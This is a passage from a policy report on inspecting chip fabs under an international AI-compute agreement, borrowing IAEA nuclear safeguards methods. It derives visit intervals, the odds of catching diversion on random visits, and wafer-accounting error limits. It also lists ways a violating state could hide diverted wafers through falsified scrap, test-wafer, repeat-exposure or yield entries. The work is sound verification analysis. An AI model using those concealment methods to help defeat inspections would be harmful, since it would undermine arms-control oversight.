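In the worst case, a violator takes an item just after the inspectors leave, and they discover the loss at their next visit. The states then need time to respond. This gives the first limit:

longest interval = conversion time − response time

The response time covers the inspectors' evaluation, their report, the governments' decision and the seizure. The table uses the shortest conversion time for each item and compares response times of four weeks and one week.

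| Diverted item | Shortest conversion time | Longest interval, four-week response | Longest interval, one-week response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare wafer | 16 weeks | 12 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Wafer halfway through the fab | 11 weeks | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Finished logic wafer | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Packaged accelerator | 3 weeks | None | 2 weeks |

If responding to a discovery takes four weeks, no schedule of visits is frequent enough for packaged accelerators. Cochran made the same objection about HEU metal. The parties to a chip agreement could shorten the response by deciding beforehand what happens after a discovery, such as letting inspectors seal suspicious wafers on the spot.

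Inspectors have an earlier deadline inside the fab than the table indicates, because diverted wafers are easiest to find while they are still in the building, and the first ones could leave after ten weeks. An inspector who came every 12 weeks might miss them. One who came monthly would visit at least twice in those ten weeks, or once if the violator rushed its wafers through in five. Finished wafers could still leave between visits, so the gates would need the permanent monitoring that Baker suggests.

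The second limit concerns the amount a violator can produce between visits:

longest interval = chip significant quantity / diverted output per day

In the middle case, if a violator diverts one whole scanner and runs it at the slower pace used earlier (65 exposures per hour), inspectors would have to come every 8.2 days to find it before it made enough exposures for one significant quantity. At the faster pace (200 per hour), they would have to come every 2.7 days.

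| Diverted capacity | Days per significant quantity | Significant quantities in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of one scanner | 267–820 | 0.04–0.1 |
| 10% of one scanner | 27–82 | 0.4–1.1 |
| One scanner | 2.7–8.2 | 4–11 |
| Ten scanners | 0.3–0.8 | 37–113 |

If inspectors came every 30 days, one diverted scanner could therefore do the EUV work for about 4 to 11 significant quantities, or 117,000 to 360,000 H100s, between visits. This is the same order of magnitude as the 17 significant quantities a month from the reference plant with 80,000 centrifuges.

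None of these chips would be usable yet, because even the oldest wafers would have been in the fab for only 30 of the 70 days they need at normal speed. The wafers would also be bulky, since the exposures are enough for 3,900 to 12,000 complete wafers, which would fill at least 156 carriers. In practice the violator would have more wafers than that, all unfinished, because none could have received its full 12 exposures in a month.

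A violator could shorten the wait by taking wafers that the fab had almost finished for a declared customer. But then the declared chips would be missing within weeks, and the fab would have to explain a drop in output.

If the parties applied both limits strictly, inspectors would have to come every few days. It would be more practical to use visits for the first limit and instruments for the second, as Goldston and colleagues propose for enrichment plants. If the inspectorate received a tamper-proof copy of each scanner's log every day, it could notice undeclared work long before the next visit, and the inspectors could then look for the wafers.

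How often inspectors would have to come also depends on the size of the significant quantity. In the small case, a scanner needs only hours to reach that quantity, so visits could never be frequent enough to meet the second limit. Monthly visits would be roughly often enough in the large case.

### When is detection still in time?

For nuclear weapons, detection comes too late once the state has a usable bomb, because the bomb may deter other countries from acting. A violator with 32,000 working chips has no such deterrent and still needs time to use the chips. During that time, other states could demand the chips or cut off the site's power. The middle case assumes a training run of 90 days, or about 13 weeks.

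Counting this time relaxes the first limit considerably. A violator that diverts packaged accelerators would need at least three weeks to build the cluster and 13 to complete a forbidden training run, or 16 weeks in total. If the response takes four weeks, inspectors could come every 12 weeks, or every nine if the cluster is already installed.

A violator with more chips can train faster. One diverted scanner at the faster pace can print the processors for 11 significant quantities between monthly visits. If the violator could package all these chips and use them together without losing efficiency, the 90-day run would take eight days. At the slower pace, with enough chips for 3.7 significant quantities, it would take 25 days. Exceeding one significant quantity therefore makes the violation larger and also shortens the time that the states were counting on for their response.

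Seizing the chips after the training run would achieve less, because the trained model is a file that the violator can copy and hide. If the violator wants the chips to run a model it already has, the harm can begin as soon as the cluster works.

Seizure also requires finding the chips and getting access to them. If an inspection at an enrichment plant fails or is refused, IAEA officials can raise the matter with the state's foreign minister and then with the agency's board, which Goldston and colleagues say could meet within hours. They call this a powerful deterrent, but inspectors still could not remove anything by force. A chip inspectorate would probably have no more power, and a violator could spread the chips over several hidden sites while the matter was being escalated.

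For these reasons, the parties should define timely detection at a fab as detection before the wafers leave it, while they are all in one known building and still need weeks of work elsewhere. Seizing the chips later is a useful fallback, especially since AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, while HEU remains usable for decades.

This standard would not help if a state openly expelled the inspectors, because the state could then finish every wafer already in the fab. An agreement might try to reduce this risk by limiting the stock of finished wafers, as the Iran deal limited enriched uranium, but large fabs produce wafers too quickly for this to work. A fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month (an invented figure) would make the 1,070 wafers for the middle case in about a day and a half.

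### Fixed visits or random ones?

Fixed monthly visits guarantee that an inspector comes while diverted wafers are in the fab, but the violator knows when. Random visits remove that advantage at the cost of the guarantee. If visits are equally likely on any day and average λ per year, the chance of at least one during a period of t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

With 12 visits a year, the chance that at least one falls within a given ten weeks is 90%. With four a year, the lowest rate Boyer gives for cascade halls, the chance is only 54%. Reaching 99% would take 24 visits a year. These are only the chances of a visit, and the inspector must still find the wafers.

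Random visits work best if the operator has to commit to its figures beforehand. The IAEA does this with "mailbox" declarations, which are time-stamped electronic records that the operator submits and cannot take back. Inspectors then check some of them at random. A fab could file each day's wafer starts, shipments and exposures per scanner. Falsifying even one day's figures would then be risky, because an inspector might arrive that afternoon.

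According to the same document, in 2014 the IAEA had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states and for short-notice inspections at 46 facilities in 13 states. At the end of 2013 it also had 278 remote monitoring systems in 123 facilities. The IAEA says it consults the state and the operator before using these methods, because the methods depend on whether both can meet the practical conditions. For example, inspectors cannot arrive unannounced if they need a visa for each trip.

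Evidence also has to last longer than the notice period. Repiped centrifuges are hard to restore within two hours, but a scanner could return to declared wafers within minutes, so even an unannounced inspector would be unlikely to see it exposing undeclared ones. The exposures would still be in the log, and more than a hundred carriers of undeclared wafers would be difficult to remove unseen if cameras covered the exits.

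A state can hide a shortage of nuclear material by borrowing some from another facility while inspectors are present, a method listed in the IAEA's 2022 glossary. A chipmaker with two fabs could do the same with wafers, or move undeclared wafers out of a fab before inspectors enter it. SMIC's automated track between two buildings would make this especially easy. Inspectors should visit linked fabs on the same day and stop transfers between them until they finish counting.

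At a fab with daily declarations, secure scanner logs and monitored gates, random visits could replace most scheduled ones. Inspectors would still need to schedule at least one visit a year for a full inventory, because the fab has to prepare for it. At a packaging plant, where the chips are only weeks from use, inspectors would need either to be there permanently or to have instruments that count every accelerator as it leaves.

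## Could wafer accounts show that one significant quantity is missing?

Wafer accounts could show that one significant quantity is missing in the middle case of 32,000 H100s, but only if inspectors verify what happened to the wafers that a fab reports as scrapped or used for tests. Wafers can be counted individually, so a fab's books should balance almost exactly, unlike those of a plant that processes uranium. The uncertainty comes from write-offs for scrapped wafers, test wafers, repeated exposures and failed dies. The write-off rates used here are assumptions, and calculations without a named source are this report's own.

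### How the nuclear test works

At each full inventory, the operator of a nuclear plant compares the material on hand with the amount the books predict. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

At a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors therefore estimate σ, the standard deviation of MUF, which describes how far measurement error alone typically moves MUF from zero.

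If the errors follow a bell curve, MUF at an honest plant exceeds 1.645σ in 5% of inventories. Inspectors who set their alarm at that level accept one false alarm in 20. If a state removes an amount M, MUF centres on M instead of zero. The alarm then goes off 95% of the time only if M is at least another 1.645σ above the alarm level. The smallest loss that inspectors can detect with this confidence is therefore

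M = 3.29σ

Accounts can detect that one significant quantity (SQ) is missing only if σ is at most 30% of that quantity. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) reports that the IAEA once used this formula to state what accounting at a given plant could detect, but had apparently dropped it as a standard. Some saw this as a move to stricter standards, but Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought it could also conceal how little the accounts could detect.

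### Plants too large for the test

In its published values, the IAEA expects σ to be 0.2% of the material at uranium enrichment plants and 1% at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The agency set these values in the 1970s, based on operating experience.

For low-enriched uranium, one SQ is 75 kg of uranium-235, so σ can be at most 23 kg. An enrichment plant that balances its books once a year and keeps σ to 0.2% of its uranium-235 throughput can meet this limit if its capacity is just under one million SWU per year or less (assuming 4.5% product and 0.3% tails). At the four-million-SWU plant that Goldston and colleagues considered, σ would be about 93 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect only losses above four SQs.

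Reprocessing plants exceed the limit by much more. Japan's Rokkasho plant has a planned throughput of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. With an error of 1%, σ is 80 kg, or ten SQs, while the rule allows 2.4 kg. In a similar calculation from 1990, which Lyman repeats, Marvin Miller of MIT put the smallest detectable loss at 246 kg, more than 30 SQs. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's work on Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that even an error of 0.7 to 0.8% would not come close to meeting the goal.

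More frequent inventories would help. In one week, Rokkasho would process about 160 kg of plutonium, so an error of 1% would be 1.6 kg, within the limit. But a full inventory of such a plant takes about a week. Operators can instead estimate the material in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs, which is called near-real-time accountancy. Kuperman and colleagues report that one of Rokkasho's systems for this had an uncertainty of 6%.

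An IAEA guide to the design of reprocessing plants accepts that larger plants have larger absolute errors. It proposes additional measures, such as process monitoring, unannounced inspections and mailbox declarations, rather than ever more measurements. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the operator at Rokkasho had to calibrate hundreds of vessels. The IAEA selected nearly 100 of them as relevant to safeguards and took part in calibrating them. Kuperman and colleagues objected in 2014 that the plant still lacked the extra measures Johnson had called for.

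The two sides largely agree on the size of σ but disagree about whether other evidence can make up for it. Monitoring probably makes diversion riskier for a state, but according to the IAEA's guide, its results are qualitative and may have no stated uncertainty. Nobody can combine such a result with σ to show that the total meets the 95% goal.

A leak at the British reprocessing plant Thorp supports both views. In 2005, the plant's accounting staff noticed the loss before its safety instruments detected it, but only eight months after the leak began. By the time workers found the leak, about 190 kg of plutonium had escaped into the building.

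### Why wafers are different

A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month starts 600,000 a year, and the roughly 1,070 wafers in the middle case are 0.18% of that. By the 3.29σ rule, σ can be at most 325 wafers, or 0.054% of a year's starts. This limit is about four times stricter than what the IAEA expects of enrichment plants and almost 20 times stricter than what it expects of reprocessing plants.

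A count of wafers could still meet the limit, because it involves no weighing or chemical analysis. The IAEA says that material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero in nuclear plants that handle only separate items, such as fuel assemblies. If it is not, inspectors look for a mistake in the records instead of running a statistical test.

Unlike powder, wafers also don't get stuck in the equipment unnoticed, and fab staff can open a carrier and count them. At a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai, the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator attributed it to powder trapped in the gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures in which staff handle plutonium. Its instruments measured trapped powder with an uncertainty of about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out that an SQ was missing. The operator spent $100 million to remove and clean the old gloveboxes and install new ones.

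Some mistakes will remain. A fab that misrecords one wafer in 10,000 makes 60 errors a year, which is well below the 325 allowed for the middle case but more than five times the 11 wafers in the small case.

### How many carriers to open

A violator could remove wafers and leave the records unchanged, so that the books still list the wafers as being in the fab. Inspectors can discover this only by looking. The IAEA calculates how many items they must check with the formula

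n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of items, d the number of falsified ones, and β the accepted chance of missing all of them. The formula assumes that inspectors choose items at random and recognise any falsified item they check.

If wafers spend three months in production, the fab has 150,000 in process, or 6,000 lots of 25. The middle case fills 43 lots. For a 90% chance of finding at least one false lot, inspectors must check

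n = 6,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/43)) ≈ 313

or about 5% of the lots. At five minutes each (an assumption), this would take 26 hours. The table compares the three cases:

| Case | False lots | Lots to check for a 90% chance | Lots to check for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 5,400 | 3,000 |
| Middle | 43 | 313 | 96 |
| Large | 214 | 65 | 20 |

In the small case, inspectors would have to open nearly every carrier in the fab.

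Spreading the theft over many lots does not help a violator if inspectors count the wafers in each carrier. If the violator took one wafer from each of 1,070 lots, inspectors would need to check only 13 lots. Looking only for empty carriers would miss the theft, because each carrier would still hold 24 wafers. The IAEA similarly distinguishes gross defects, where all or most of an item is missing, from partial ones.

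A violator could also fill the carriers with worthless wafers. Inspectors would then need to examine the patterns or identification marks, and they might not recognise every substitute. If they recognised a false lot only 80% of the time, checking 313 lots would give an 84% chance of detection instead of 90%.

### What a fab could write off

A more careful violator would change the records so that they balance. The IAEA warns of "MUF tuners", which are unverified entries, such as discarded material, that an operator can use to set MUF to any value. A fab that diverted 1,070 wafers could record them as scrap and still report a MUF of zero.

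The table shows how many missing wafers four kinds of account entry could hide. The figures are for a fab assumed to make only H100s, with 12 EUV exposures per wafer and 65 dies per wafer, 30 of them good.

| Entry | Assumed amount per year | Equivalent in middle cases | Share that would have to be false to hide one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapped wafers | 6,000 (1% of starts) | 5.6 | 18% |
| Test wafers | 30,000 (5% of starts) | 28 | 3.6% |
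| Repeated EUV exposures | 144,000 (2% of exposures) | 11 | 9% |
| Failed dies | 21 million (54% of dies) | 660 | 0.15% |

The real rates will differ between fabs and over time. Whatever they are, a fab of this size could hide one middle-case significant quantity by overstating its rate of scrap, test wafers or repeated exposures by 0.18 percentage points, or its rate of failed dies by 0.08 points.

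**Scrapped wafers** are the easiest to verify. The fab could keep every scrapped wafer, whole or in pieces, until inspectors have had a chance to see it. If 1,070 of 6,000 scrap entries were false, checking 13 at random would give a 90% chance of finding one. Inspectors should concentrate on wafers reported as scrapped late in production. A wafer reported as scrapped early would still need most of its exposures, and those would appear in the scanner logs if the fab secretly finished it. Nuclear scrap is harder to check. Press reports in the mid-1990s put the plutonium in fuel scrap at Tokai at 100 to 150 kg, and Lyman notes that the measurement error for the most contaminated scrap was 10 to 50%.

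Test wafers need more checks, about 65 out of 30,000, because false entries would be a smaller share of the total. Fabs can also polish and reuse test wafers, so one wafer may appear in the books several times. Each would need a permanent number, and inspectors would have to treat a polished wafer as the same object.

**Repeated exposures** leave no physical evidence to keep. When an exposure goes wrong, the fab can strip off the light-sensitive coating, apply a new one and expose the wafer again. A violator could bring in undeclared bare wafers and log their 12,800 exposures as repeats on declared ones. The wafer account would show no gap because the extra wafers were never recorded.

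To catch this from the exposure total alone, inspectors would have to predict the fab's 144,000 repeats with a σ of about 3,900, or 2.7%. Such accuracy seems unlikely if the repeat rate changes whenever the fab introduces a new product. Inspectors could do better by comparing the scanner log with other records. A genuine repeat normally follows a measurement that found a fault, so a group of repeats without recorded faults would be suspicious. Monitored gates would also help, because the undeclared wafers have to enter and leave the building.

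**Failed dies** offer the most room for hiding missing chips. To check the number of working chips from the number of wafers, inspectors would need to know the expected yield with a σ of 0.025 percentage points. No prediction of yield is likely to be that accurate. In the defect model used earlier, halving the assumed number of defects raised the yield from 45% to 67%. If the fab reported a yield one percentage point too low, it could hide 390,000 chips, or 12 middle cases.

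But inspectors could retest a random sample of the failed dies if the fab and the packaging plants kept them all. If 32,000 of the 21 million entries were false, inspectors would need to check about 1,500 dies for a 90% chance of finding a false entry. The 21 million dies would weigh about 30 tonnes, so storing them would be possible. False alarms would be a harder problem, because factory tests sometimes reject a good die by mistake. If that happened to one die in 1,000, inspectors would find one or two innocent cases in each sample, about as many as they would find from a real diversion. They would therefore have to look for missing or substituted dies, not merely for ones that worked.

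A real fab would probably also make phone and computer processors, which would make the yield account more useful. If a tenth of the wafers carried AI dies, the fab would have to understate the AI dies' yield by 0.8 percentage points to hide one middle case, and inspectors could retest about 150 failed dies instead of 1,500. The wafer count would be no more useful, because 1,070 wafers would still be the same share of the total.

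Wafers are therefore the best basis for the accounts. The exposure log covers undeclared wafers, which a wafer count misses, but it cannot support as strict a statistical test.

### The smallest loss the accounts could reveal

Inspectors can detect smaller losses from a fab's accounts if they verify more of its write-offs. The table uses three levels of remaining uncertainty, each given as a share of a year's wafer starts. The highest, 1%, might apply if inspectors took most write-offs on trust. The lowest, 0.01%, would require them to trace almost every wafer. Each entry is the smallest number of H100s whose loss inspectors could detect under the 3.29σ rule.

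| σ, as a share of yearly starts | Small fab (10,000 wafers a month) | Medium fab (50,000) | Large fab (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 118,000 | 590,000 | 1.2 million |
| 0.1% | 12,000 | 59,000 | 118,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,200 | 5,900 | 12,000 |

With an uncertainty (σ) of 1%, the accounts could show that a significant quantity is missing only in the large case of 160,000 chips, and only at a small fab. At 0.1%, they could do so in the large case at all three fabs and in the middle case at the small one. Detecting the middle case would require a σ of about 0.05% at a medium fab and 0.03% at a large one. The accounts could not detect the small case of 320 chips at any of the fabs, since even the small fab would need a σ of about three wafers a year.

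These results assume that the remaining uncertainty is random, but a dishonest fab chooses its false entries. Inspectors should therefore base σ on what they have verified rather than on how steady the fab's past figures are, because a fab that overstated its scrap by the same amount every year would have very steady figures.

Closing the accounts every month would help inspectors detect a sudden theft. Suppose the medium fab's monthly accounts have a σ of 250 wafers, or 0.5% of that month's starts. Inspectors could detect a loss of about 820 wafers within the month, which is less than one middle case. But if the violator took 89 wafers a month for a year, no single month would stand out. If the monthly errors were independent, they would add up to a yearly σ of about 870 wafers, and the smallest detectable loss over the year would be about 2,850 wafers, or 2.7 middle cases. If the errors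 all went in the same direction, the smallest detectable loss would be even larger.

A state with several fabs could divide the theft among them, for instance by taking 107 wafers from each of ten medium fabs. Even with a σ of 0.01%, or 60 wafers, inspectors could not reliably detect a loss below 197 wafers at any one fab. But if the errors at the ten fabs were independent, the σ for their combined accounts would be only 190 wafers, and inspectors could reliably detect a total loss of about 620 wafers. They should therefore test the accounts of the whole country as well as those of each fab.
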